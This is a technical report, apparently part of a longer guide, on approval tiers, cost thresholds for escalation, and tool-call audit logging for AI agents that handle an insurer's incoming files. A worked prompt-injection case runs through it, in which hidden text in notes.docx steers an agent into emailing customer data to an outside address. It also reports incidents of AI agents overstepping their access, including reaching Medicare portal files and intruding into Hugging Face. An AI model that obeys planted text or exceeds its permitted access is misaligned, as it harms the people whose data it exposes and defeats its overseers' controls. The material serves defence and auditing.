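Whether a file needs human approval depends on both the file and what the agent is about to do with it. If the agent reads claims.csv on an isolated machine, the insurer can delete the machine afterwards and nobody outside has learned anything. But if the agent emails the file to a stranger, the insurer can't undo the disclosure of the bank details in it. The pipeline therefore makes the decision once at intake, and again at the tool gateway whenever the agent tries to send, change or delete something.

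The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists reversibility among the factors that determine how much damage an agent can do. An agent can move a meeting it booked at the wrong time, but it cannot take back a message it sent to an outside party. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, drew attention to news reports of a small incident involving an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and could not undo the change.

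A file's risk depends on its destination as well as its contents. Returning claims.csv to the supplier's real address discloses nothing new, but sending it to every employee of the insurer could break data-protection rules even though the file never leaves the company. A content scanner would return the same result in both cases.

An agent can work on very sensitive files if it cannot do much with them. In a case that IMDA describes, Bank of Singapore uses agents to read customers' tax submissions and dividend statements and draft a memo on where their wealth came from. The agents run only when a predefined workflow starts them, and they make no decisions. People check the extracted figures and approve the final memo.

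Reading a file changes nothing on disk, but it isn't fully reversible because the text stays in the agent's context window and can influence every later call. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means mapping how untrusted data could move through a system. A gateway can apply a simple version by marking the session once the agent opens a file from outside. From then on, any message to a new address needs approval, even if the message itself looks harmless.

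### Fixed rules and risk scores

A fixed rule ties signals to an outcome, such as "refuse any archive in which two parsers find different contents". Anyone can read it, test it and explain afterwards why it stopped a file. It deals badly with several weak signals at once, and an attacker who learns the rule can make a file that narrowly avoids triggering it. A risk score combines the signals into one number, and the pipeline escalates every file above a threshold. This handles combinations of weak signals better, but somebody has to show that files scoring 70 are more dangerous than files scoring 40.

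An attacker can also manipulate the score when a language model produces it. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a page of advice from Amazon's cloud business, warns that hostile content could cause such a model to rate a request as low-risk. The sentence hidden in notes.docx could do this if it also said that the company's security team had already checked the attachment. AWS therefore recommends that fixed logic make the decision, with a model's rating as an optional input that the logic checks again.

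*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) measured how well a score separates dangerous actions from safe ones. Turan hand-labelled 125 actions by coding agents as safe, needing approval or forbidden, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a language model scored the rest from 0 to 100. When the threshold was low enough to catch every dangerous action, the system also escalated nearly every safe one. This is a poor result, but the test was very hard. Turan chose many ambiguous and disguised actions, and 83 of the 125 were dangerous, a far larger share than that of harmful files in an insurer's ordinary mail.

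The labels were open to dispute. Turan had a language model judge the same actions in cautious, pragmatic and strict compliance roles. The model called 87 actions safe in the pragmatic role but only 45 in the cautious one. Agreement among all three roles was 0.52, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Because a language model made all the judgements, this figure is weak evidence of how much human reviewers would disagree. The differences do show that an organisation has to decide how much risk it accepts before it can tell whether a score is accurate.

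Rules and scores work well together when applied in a fixed order. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" that applies deny rules first, then allow rules, and sends whatever remains to a person. In a file pipeline, a score fits best in the last step, where it can identify which of the remaining files are worth a reviewer's time. It should never override a deny rule, because an attacker could then get a denied file through just by manipulating its score.

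### What published guidance recommends

Most published advice sorts actions into tiers by impact and reversibility. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* defines three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk actions run while an operator receives a notice, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. In the companion page on critical decisions, read-only operations run freely, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and external communications belong to a stricter class with payments and deletions.

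When the agent handles strangers' files, letting all read-only operations run freely is risky because prompt injection enters through what the agent reads. The notice tier also doesn't suit outgoing mail, because the message has already gone out by the time the operator reads the notice.

Government advice is similar but stricter. On 1 May, the US cyber security agency CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to TechInformed, the guidance calls for human approval of actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records and network egress (data leaving the organisation's network). It also calls for requests to delete logs to be held until a person approves them. The document itself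 recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this would bar the insurer's agent from claims.csv.

One scenario in the guidance shows why the pipeline should decide again at each call. An organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its e-mail, contracts and financial systems, and checks those permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action.

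If every outgoing message needs approval, an insurer that answers hundreds of suppliers a day will have a long queue. To shorten it, AWS suggests letting a reviewer approve a narrow pattern once, so that later actions matching it go ahead without another review. A pattern such as "Send a receipt with no attachments to this supplier's registered address" would be reasonable, but "Send e-mail" is too broad because it removes human oversight from a whole class of actions.

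IMDA describes how Dayos, which sells business automation, used tiers when it replaced its own IT helpdesk software with an agent. Dayos scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step.

| Tier | Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password reset | Act alone, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
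| 2 | 30% | Repairing a failed connection between systems | Diagnose and propose, then wait for an engineer |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

The Dayos case shows that tiers can work in a real office. It reports annual savings of $121,000 in licence fees, but doesn't count the agent's mistakes or the bad proposals that engineers stopped. The rest of the guidance has even less data behind it. The AWS pages contain no measurements, the agencies' scenario is invented, and Huang and Zhou classify designs without testing them. Agreement between so many organisations is also weak evidence, because they may well have read one another's drafts. A better argument for tiers comes from working out the consequences of each choice.

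### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a step does harm and L the loss if it does. A review costs c. The reviewer stops a share h of harmful steps (the catch rate) and wrongly refuses a share f of harmless ones. Refusing a harmless step causes a loss of B through delay, repeated work or lost business. Refusing a harmful one causes no loss.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
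| Allow | p·L |
| Escalate | c + p·(1 − h)·L + (1 − p)·f·B |
| Refuse | (1 − p)·B |

The cost of escalating has three parts: the review, the harm that the reviewer misses, and the harmless items that the reviewer refuses. Escalating is cheaper than allowing when that sum is below p·L. Subtracting p·(1 − h)·L from both sides gives

p·h·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B

On the left is the harm that a review prevents, and on the right is what the review costs. Escalating is cheaper than refusing when

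p·(1 − h)·L + c + (1 − p)·f·B < (1 − p)·B

Solving both conditions for p gives a lower and an upper threshold:

lower = (c + f·B) / (h·L + f·B)

upper = ((1 − f)·B − c) / ((1 − h)·L + (1 − f)·B)

Suppose a leak costs the insurer €50,000 and refusing a harmless file costs €200. A review takes ten minutes, and the reviewer costs €60 an hour, so c is €10. The reviewer catches 80 per cent of harmful files and refuses 5 per cent of harmless ones. All these values are assumptions. They give a lower threshold of 20 / 40,010, or about 0.05 per cent, and an upper threshold of 180 / 10,190, or about 1.8 per cent.

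| Chance of harm | Allow | Escalate | Refuse | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | €10 | €22 | €200 | Allow |
| 0.6% | €300 | €80 | €199 | Escalate |
| 3% | €1,500 | €320 | €194 | Refuse |

Above the upper threshold, refusing a file unseen is cheaper than sending it to this reviewer, who misses one harmful file in five. This may be surprising, since people tend to send the most suspicious files to a reviewer. At a 3 per cent chance of harm, the misses alone cost an average of €300 per file, more than the insurer would lose by refusing every such file. A better reviewer would raise the threshold. With a catch rate of 95 per cent, escalation would be the cheapest choice up to a 6.7 per cent chance of harm.

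Sometimes no chance of harm justifies a review. The two thresholds leave a gap between them only if

(h − f)·L·B / (L + B) > c

With the insurer's numbers, the left side is about €149, so a review that cost more than this would not be worth its cost. The term h − f is the important one. It is zero for a reviewer who refuses 60 per cent of harmful files and 60 per cent of harmless ones. That reviewer stops a good deal of harm but does not distinguish harmful files from harmless ones. The insurer would do better to allow or refuse everything in that class and save the reviewer's time.

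*Act or Escalate?* (2026), a paper on when language models should hand a decision to a person, uses a simpler version of the rule. The agent escalates if its confidence is below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of review to the cost of an error. This assumes, in effect, that the only expense of review is the reviewer's time and that review leaves no errors behind. With the insurer's numbers, the lower threshold is 0.02 per cent instead of 0.05, and there is no upper threshold because refusing is not an option.

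*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a rule for deferring to an imperfect expert, but it doesn't carry over to file approval. In the paper's model, a junior agent can hand a whole task to a senior one. At the last step, it should do so only if its confidence is below q − γ/L, where q is the senior's chance of being right, γ is the penalty for asking and L is the loss from a wrong answer. If the senior is right 80 per cent of the time, a junior that is 99 per cent sure should finish the task itself, because the senior's answer would replace one more likely to be right. A file reviewer, however, can only block a file or let it through. Review can't make a harmless file harmful, so catching 80 per cent of harmful files is worthwhile even when 99.9 per cent of all files are harmless.

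### How uncertain the numbers are

The rule gives exact thresholds, but nobody knows p or L exactly. L is especially easy to underestimate. Suppose nine leaks in ten cost the insurer €5,000 each and the tenth costs €455,000 because criminals use the bank details. The rule uses the average, which is €50,000. An insurer that based L on a typical past incident would use €5,000 and set its lower threshold ten times too high.

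| Assumption changed | Escalate from | Up to |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 1.8% |
| Catch rate 50% | 0.08% | 0.7% |
| Loss €5,000 | 0.5% | 15% |
| Loss €500,000 | 0.005% | 0.18% |
| Cost of refusing a harmless file €2,000 | 0.27% | 16% |

Estimating p usually starts from a base rate. Suppose the insurer receives 5,000 files a week and one of them is harmful, or 0.02 per cent. If encryption is 30 times as common among harmful files as among harmless ones, an encrypted file has about a 0.6 per cent chance of being harmful. If unknown senders are also five times as common among harmful files, multiplying again gives about 3 per cent for an encrypted file from an unknown sender. This second multiplication is valid only if the two signals are independent. Criminals who encrypt their attachments probably also write from new addresses, so 3 per cent is likely too high, and using it would move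 the file from escalation to refusal.

The base rate is hard to measure. Even if the insurer had carefully checked 5,000 files and found none harmful, the true rate could be as high as 0.06 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, which is above the lower threshold. Attackers also change their methods once a pipeline starts to stop them. A regular audit of a random sample of allowed files, like the one at Dayos, helps keep the estimate current, but the sample will rarely include a harmful file if only one in 5,000 is harmful.

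*Act or Escalate?* proves that expected cost rises as an agent's stated confidence moves further from its real accuracy. The insurer should therefore compare a model's confidence statements with outcomes before using one, such as "98 per cent sure", as p.

Large errors in the estimates often don't change the decision. The escalation range in the example runs from 0.05 to 1.8 per cent, a factor of about 35, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three will often lead to the same choice. It makes sense to set p and L roughly for classes of files and actions, such as "encrypted archive from a known supplier" or "personal data to a new address", and turn the results into fixed rules. The inputs aren't precise enough to justify calculating a separate probability for every file.

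Limits also change the calculation. If the pipeline removes the account numbers from a table, the loss from a leak might fall from €50,000 to €1,000. The lower threshold would then rise to about 2.5 per cent, so a file with a 0.6 per cent chance of harm would no longer need a reviewer.

The insurer must also check how many cases its thresholds will send to reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a percentage doesn't define a policy until someone converts it into an expected number of cases for human review. Suppose a filter flags 90 per cent of harmful files and 2 per cent of harmless ones. With 5,000 files a week, reviewers receive about 101 cases, of which at most one is harmful, and spend 17 hours on them. If the filter flags 5 per cent of harmless files instead, the work takes 42 hours a week and needs a full-time employee.

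A long queue may also reduce h, which the formula treats as fixed. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 cases and then becomes steadily less reliable. On the set of 125 actions, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through when every action was escalated, but only 42 per cent got through when 64 per cent of actions were escalated. The result follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan says, so it does not measure how real people perform. It does show that the insurer cannot choose the number of escalations and the catch rate independently.

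### Questions for people and questions for tools

The value of h depends heavily on what the reviewer has to decide. A claims manager who sees the macro code from invoice.xlsm has little basis for judging whether it is malicious. Her refusals would depend on how alarming the code looked, so h would be close to f and the review would add almost nothing. A malware scanner, or an isolated machine that runs the macro and records what it does, is a better check. Tools should also compare hashes, detect file types and search 1,200 rows for account numbers.

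The same manager can answer questions that can't be answered by scanning the file, because they depend on agreements and relationships that don't appear in it. She may know that the supplier promised accident photographs this week and always encrypts them. She can also tell whether a new contact at the supplier is entitled to see the claims, or call to find out.

| Question | Who should answer |
|---|---|
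| Is this macro malicious? | Malware tools, then a security analyst |
| Do two parsers find the same contents? | Software |
| Does the message contain bank details? | Software |
| Did we expect this file from this sender? | The employee who deals with the sender |
| May this recipient have these data? | The person responsible for the data |
| Did anyone here ask for this action? | The employee who gave the agent the task |

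*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that every flag include the reason automation cannot decide, which is a useful test when designing an escalation rule. If the best available reason is "the score was high", the reviewer has no question to answer, and the pipeline should apply a limit or refuse the file instead. "The archive is encrypted, and we need to know whether you expected it" gives the reviewer something to check. She should check it by calling a number the insurer already has, because a forger would also confirm the file if asked by e-mail.

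An expected file can still be dangerous, since attackers also break into honest suppliers' accounts. The manager's answer lowers p but doesn't replace the scan.

### The supplier's four files

For the insurer's archive, the signals and the rule lead to these decisions.

| File | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| claims.csv | Process with limits | The summary doesn't need the account numbers, so the pipeline removes that column from the agent's copy |
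| invoice.xlsm | Process with limits | The agent receives the cell values, and the macros stay in storage |
| photos.zip | Escalate | No tool can inspect the images, but an employee can find out whether the supplier sent them |
| notes.docx | Refuse | It contains hidden text that asks for files to go to an outside address |

If the supplier confirms the photographs and gives the password by telephone, photos.zip goes back to intake. The extractor unpacks it, scans the images and completes the six manifest rows that had no hash. The agent never needs the password. If nobody can reach the supplier, the pipeline refuses the file, which delays the claims somewhat.

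The hidden sentence in notes.docx is unlikely to have an honest purpose. Even at a 50 per cent chance of harm, escalating the file would cost about €5,000 on average, compared with €100 for refusing it, so the agent should refuse. An employee can still read the visible notes on an isolated machine, so little is lost if the refusal is a mistake. The security team should receive the document as a report of a possible attack.

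The discovery also affects the other three files, because they came in the same message. Somebody may have forged the supplier's address or broken into its mail account. The agent can still summarise the table and the invoice in their limited form, since neither task sends anything out. The reply to the supplier now has to wait for a person, even if it matches a pattern that a reviewer approved earlier.

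Even if the hidden-text check had missed the sentence and the agent had obeyed it, a gateway rule against sending personal data to unknown addresses would still have blocked the message.

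## Recording tool calls and what the model read

Suppose the hidden-text check missed the sentence in notes.docx, the agent obeyed it, and the gateway blocked the outgoing message. No data left the company, but the insurer still has to find out why its agent tried to send customers' details to a stranger, and whether it had tried before. The manifest describes only what arrived, so to trace what happened afterwards, the insurer needs a record of each tool call and of the text that reached the model.

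### What a tool-call record contains

No standard specifies which fields to record, so this list is a matter of judgement. Each field is included because an investigator is likely to ask the question beside it.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Event identifier | Which call is this? |
| Parent identifier | Which event in the same task did it follow? |
| Time, with offset from UTC | When did it happen, in a form that people in other time zones can compare? |
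| Agent and model version | Which software made the request? |
| User | For whom was the agent acting? |
| Tool and version | Which program did the work? |
| Arguments | What exactly did the agent ask for? |
| Input file hashes | Which bytes did the tool work on? |
| Policy version | Which rules applied at that moment? |
| Decision | Did the gateway allow, redact, escalate or block the call, and under which rule? |
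| Result, or its hash | What came back? |
| Error | What went wrong, if anything? |

The policy version lets an investigator check each call against the rules in force at the time. If the insurer tightens its rules in November, an investigator who checks an October call against the new rules will wrongly conclude that the gateway failed. The user field matters because organisations sometimes run an agent under one shared account, and the insurer's mail server would then log only that "the agent" sent a message. According to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, shared accounts and borrowed user credentials make it hard to attribute an action to anybody.

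### Three records from the supplier's archive

The pipeline unpacked the archive at intake, so the agent's "extract" call only gives it access to what intake released. Intake released a copy of claims.csv without the account numbers (hash 3e90), the cell values from invoice.xlsm (77f1), and notes.docx (d319). The encrypted photos.zip is still waiting for an employee. All values in the table are invented, and the times are UTC on 5 October 2026.

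| Field | First call | Second call | Third call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | e-201 | e-202 | e-203 |
| Parent | e-200, the employee's request | e-201 | e-202 |
| Time requested | 09:14:02.118 | 09:14:05.940 | 09:14:19.377 |
| Agent and model | claims-agent 2.4, model build 0826 | same | same |
| User | employee 0417 | same | same |
| Tool | extract 1.9 | read_document 3.1 | send_email 2.2 |
| Arguments | archive 4b1e | item d319 | an outside address, subject, body, three attachments |
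| Input hashes | 4b1e | d319 | 3e90, 77f1, d319 |
| Policy version | 28 September | same | same |
| Decision | allow | allow | block: personal data to an unknown address |
| Result | three items released, photos.zip withheld | text of 1,900 characters, hash a5c8 | none, the tool never ran |
| Time finished | 09:14:02.611 | 09:14:06.102 | – |
| Error | none | none | none |

An investigator would start with the blocked message and work backwards. The parent identifier of e-203 leads to the reading of notes.docx. The outside address appears in the stored text, a5c8, but not in the employee's request, e-200.

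The attachment hashes 3e90 and 77f1 don't appear in the manifest because the pipeline made those copies after intake, but a separate entry links 3e90 to claims.csv. If the message had gone out, the insurer could therefore have told 1,200 people that a stranger had their names but not their account numbers.

The parent identifier shows only the order of events. Wang and colleagues exclude order from the relations in their survey because it doesn't prove that one step depended on another.

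### Why results matter as much as requests

The call "read item d319" would look the same if notes.docx had contained no hidden sentence, or if an older version of the reading tool had skipped white text. The insurer can see what the tool passed on only by checking the result.

If the tool read a stored file, the insurer could recover a lost result by running the same version of the tool again. But a web page, or the results of a search or database query, may have changed by the next day, so the recorded result may be the only copy.

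A hash can replace a tool call's arguments or result in the log only if somebody has kept the full text elsewhere or can regenerate it exactly. With only the hash of a result, an investigator can confirm that a given document is the one the tool returned, but can't recover the document itself. Storing everything in full has its own risks, which redaction and access limits can reduce.

### Why the gateway should write the record

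The gateway's record doesn't depend on what the model writes. If developers instead relied on the agent to list what it did at the end of each task, the model might omit a call or describe one that never ran. The hidden sentence in notes.docx could also include an instruction to leave the e-mail off the list.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format, allows an agent with no independently verified identity to keep its own records, but requires those records to be identifiable as the agent's own. For better-verified agents, it recommends a separate recorder with its own signing key, because an agent could omit or alter entries without anyone outside noticing. Sharif adds that a separate component has no incentive to do so. This is reasonable for the software, but the company that runs it may well prefer that a regulator not find a leak, and only protection against later changes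 to the records addresses that.

A gateway can also miss calls. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tracing system for coding agents that uses hooks, which are points where the harness runs extra code. The hooks fire before and after a tool call, when the user submits a request, and when the agent asks for permission. The system also keeps an unchanged copy of the session transcript, because hooks may not catch every route to a tool.

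The insurer can check the harness's transcript against the gateway's log. If the transcript contains nine tool calls and the log contains eight, one call bypassed the gateway or the gateway lost an entry. Either would be worth investigating.

### Recording a call before and after it runs

In the worked records, the gateway writes everything up to and including the decision before the tool runs, and the rest afterwards. Both entries are necessary because each covers a case where the other fails.

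If the gateway logged a message only after sending it, a crash during the send could leave no trace of a message that had already gone out. A later entry can also show only that a message was permissible, not that anybody checked it before it left. Sharif's first version, from March 2026, had this weakness, and the August revision corrects it by requiring an earlier entry for every refused or escalated decision. With only an entry made before sending, the insurer would know that the message had been allowed, but not whether the mail server had accepted it.

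| Entry before | Entry after | What an investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Present | The call ran, and the outcome is known |
| Allowed | Missing | The outcome is unknown, and the action may have happened |
| Blocked | Missing | The normal pattern for a refused call |
| Blocked | Present | The block failed |
| Missing | Present | The call bypassed the check, or the log lost an entry |

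If the mail tool times out after sending a message, the harness may retry the call, and the recipient may get the message twice. The agent should check the mail server's log for the first message before it repeats the call.

These conclusions are sound only if the gateway refuses to run a call whose first entry it could not save. A full disk on the log server would then stop the agent. That risk seems worth accepting for outgoing mail, but if the agent is reading a file that intake has already released, an insurer could reasonably let it continue for a few minutes and save the entries later.

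### From the file to the context window

The model does not always read exactly what a tool call returns. Long documents may not fit in the context window, so the harness may cut the text into chunks, pass on only some of them, or replace older material with a summary. To establish what the model read, the insurer has to trace each chunk and summary to the file it came from.

If the harness cuts the text of notes.docx into 1,000-character chunks that overlap by 100 characters, and a model later summarises them, each chunk and summary gets its own hash and a link to its source.

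| Piece | Hash | Source | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| word/document.xml | 7ab0 | d319 (notes.docx) | intake extractor |
| Extracted text, 1,900 characters | a5c8 | 7ab0 | read_document 3.1 |
| Chunk 1, characters 1 to 1,000 | 12fe | a5c8 | harness |
| Chunk 2, characters 901 to 1,900 | c4d7 | a5c8 | harness |
| Summary | 9b03 | 12fe and c4d7 | model build 0826 |

If the hidden sentence begins at character 1,212, it is in chunk 2 and not in chunk 1. If the input to a model call included 12fe but neither c4d7 nor the summary, the model did not receive the sentence from this document in that call. If the input included only the summary, the investigator has to read the summary to see whether it still contains the instruction.

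The audit trail also needs a record of each model call, containing the model version, the settings and an ordered list of the hashes of everything in the context window. The tool gateway can't supply this record because the harness assembles the context, so the record has to come from the harness or from a separate program between the harness and the model provider.

In a typical design, the harness resends the whole conversation with every call, so storing the full input each time would save the same text repeatedly. If each step adds one piece of similar size, n calls carry n(n + 1)/2 pieces in total. That is 36 pieces for the insurer's eight calls and 5,050 for a task with a hundred calls, of which only 100 are different. Storing each piece once and recording each call's input as a list of hashes avoids this repetition.

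Hashes cannot show whether a summary is accurate. Wang and colleagues make the same reservation about derivation in general, since a text can come from a source and still misstate it. Hashes also cannot show which part of its context a model used for a particular sentence. It is safer to list every piece of the context as a possible source. The list will include pieces the model did not use, but it will also include the actual source, provided the harness recorded everything it supplied.

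### What a rerun can reproduce

Some steps should give identical results when rerun. The same extractor version, run on the same bytes with the same settings, should return items with the same hashes. If it doesn't, the file, the tool or the record has probably changed. Fixed gateway rules also give the same decision for the same arguments, as long as the insurer has kept the old rules and any lists they use, such as the list of known addresses.

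A language model is much less repeatable. Most services choose each next piece of text partly at random, and even with that randomness turned off, small numerical differences between computers can change a word and everything after it. The provider may also have withdrawn that version of the model. If the insurer reran the task and the agent ignored the hidden sentence, the sentence might still have caused harm the first time.

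Investigators can test the hidden sentence's effect by repeating one step many times. They rebuild the context as it was just before e-203, replace the mail tool with a dummy, and ask the model for its next call 100 times. Then they delete the hidden sentence and do the same again. If the model calls the tool to send the files in 37 runs with the sentence and in none without it, that would be strong evidence that the sentence makes this model send files.

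Even so, zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, so the model might occasionally do it unprompted. The experiment also measures how the model tends to behave, so we can only infer what happened on 5 October, though here the inference is fairly safe. Wang and colleagues treat all such claims of dependence as inferred. In most cases, a log can show that the agent read a document and then acted, but someone has to test whether it would have acted differently without the document.

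### Why stated reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out some reasoning before they call a tool, and the harness can store it. The entry before e-203 might read "The supplier wants copies sent to its archive address." An investigator should read this reasoning because it suggests where to look, but it is text the model generated, not a measurement of the computation that produced the call.

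Wang and colleagues rank the links in a trace by their origin. The runtime records some as the agent works, such as the link between a call and its output. A person or a model infers others afterwards. The agent declares the rest, for example by citing a source. Wang and colleagues rate these declared links as the weakest. A model may cite a passage it didn't use, or act on something it never mentions. Asking the agent later why it sent a message has the same weakness, because its answer is also newly written text.

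### Connecting a conclusion to its evidence

A complete trail of a long task can run to thousands of entries, and reading them in order is slow. The LEDGER system is designed to let a reviewer start from the agent's final claim and work backwards. First, ordinary, predictable software turns the transcript into separate records and marks any rows it doesn't recognise. A language model then groups the records into pieces of work, such as inspecting a file or running a test, and adds links such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports".

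Kim and colleagues tried it on two sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, and reported at the end that the tests passed. The trace showed that after the first version passed its tests, the agent checked how the library handles missing nodes, added a safeguard and wrote another test for it. A reviewer could see from the trace which test covered which behaviour, a detail the final report left out.

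Kim and colleagues demonstrated the idea in two sessions but did not measure whether it helps reviewers work faster or catch more errors, and two sessions would be too few to establish either. They warn that the model's groupings and links may be incomplete or wrong, so they keep the original records visible beside the graph. In a pipeline that handles strangers' files, an instruction hidden in a file could also influence the model that builds the graph.

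There is still little research on the whole chain from document to action. None of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues catalogued tests all of it. Few of the systems they reviewed record detailed traces and use them for several purposes, such as debugging, audit and recovery, and descriptions of the systems seldom mention any protection against later changes to the trace.

The survey may have missed some systems because it started from 15 chosen works and followed citations. Of its 71 works, 17 are preprints that have not passed peer review. An insurer should still ask a vendor that promises full traceability how it tested the claim.

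### Two formats for agent records

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names for monitoring data so that products from different companies can exchange it. The project describes work in spans, each a single operation with a start, an end and usually a parent span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each request to a model.

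The conventions have grown quickly. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.38 added details of tool calls, 1.39 covered a common protocol for connecting models to tools, and 1.40 added a span for retrieving documents. An earlier design logged every message as a separate event, but long conversations produced so many events that engineers struggled to search them.

OpenTelemetry's attribute table marks the chat history given to the model, including the arguments and results of earlier tool calls, as "opt-in". A developer can therefore follow the conventions and still not store what the agent read. This default is sensible for a dashboard that many engineers can open, but useless to the insurer's investigators. Monitoring software also tends to send a span only when the operation ends, so a crash can lose the entry that matters most.

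Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* has the opposite priorities. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is not itself a standard, and it expires on 19 February 2027.

| | OpenTelemetry conventions | Agent Audit Trail draft |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Monitoring and debugging | Evidence for an audit |
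| Status | In development | Individual proposal |
| Unit | A span with a start and an end | A record written before, during or after an action |
| Arguments and results | Full text, if the developer opts in | Hashes only, with any full text in a separate system |

The draft's tool-call record must contain the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. The matching response record holds a hash of the result and the call's identifier. Leaving out the raw data protects the people named in it, but an insurer that implemented only this part could not say who was meant to receive the e-mail, so it would also have to build the separate store.

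The insurer would need to adjust other parts of the draft for its purpose. The draft has no field for the user on whose behalf the agent acts, and it makes the model version optional. In an entry written before an action, the outcome "success" means the action was permitted, while in one written afterwards it means the action was completed. The draft also gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed that date.

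Neither format is stable enough for a long-term archive. OpenTelemetry has moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository, which had no official release by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026). The insurer would do better to keep its own short list of fields, define each one, and convert the records to either format when another system needs them.

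### A missing file name in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A correctly formatted log can still lack a value that someone needs. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can find and summarise documents the user has access to, and Microsoft's audit log should list the files Copilot used. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log recording that access.

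The log still recorded that a user had talked to Copilot, but heise online's *AI assistant* describes the entry as empty. An employer investigating a departing employee could have seen that the conversation took place without learning that Copilot had summarised a customer list in it.

Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* gives Korman's account of what followed. Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August, about six weeks after his report. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity had disclosed the problem a year earlier. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but issued no public vulnerability number, saying that customers would get the fix automatically. It also told Korman that it did not plan to tell customers about the flaw.

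This is only Korman's side, but the reasoning he quotes from Microsoft leaves out the fact that an automatic fix corrects future audit log entries, not old ones. Customers who didn't know about the gap had no reason to distrust a log that listed no file, and some may have relied on it in an investigation.

After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) repeated the kind of request that had caused trouble, and the audit record listed the files. One successful request is limited evidence that the fix was complete. Datadog Security Labs found a related gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Some administrative changes produced no log entry, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged.

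Korman discovered by accident that some log entries were unreliable, while generating them to test a product. An organisation can check for this deliberately by having the agent read a marked test file every day, with the request worded differently each time, and checking that the file's hash appears in the record.

### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reached non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was working on an internal evaluation, using a model without the usual public safeguards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, puts the access at around 4 to 5 a.m. Australian eastern time on 19 June.

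OpenAI had records of the run, but no one there acted on them for about eight weeks. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September.

OpenAI could tell the agency from its records that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. The e-mail also said that the review had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". The reliability of that finding depends on how complete the records were, because a search of a trail that omits results can miss a disclosure.

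Services Australia also had its own server logs, which its security team was still reviewing on 18 September to check that the agent had done no more than the e-mail described. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reported that investigators were still examining the agency's statement that the agent had written files to an internal server. A copy of the relevant tool calls, with exact times and arguments, would have let the agency compare them with its logs line by line. OpenAI offered a briefing and "supporting evidence", but the published accounts don't establish what the agency received.

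OpenAI attributed the four weeks between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing OpenAI's own post, reports that the company has since conceded it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The agency also lost some time because the e-mail went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

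The widely quoted delay of 84 days also shows why a record needs a UTC offset. It runs from 18 June, the US date of the access, to 10 September, the Australian date of the e-mail. Measured in a single time zone, the delay is slightly under 83 days. The difference hardly matters here, but the same error between two server logs could make a reply appear to come before its request.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

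The following month, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. If that is right, Hugging Face's monitoring caught the intrusion before OpenAI's did.

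The records later made a detailed reconstruction possible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated independently. Infosecurity Magazine reports their finding that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that roughly 700 of them later took part in the attack.

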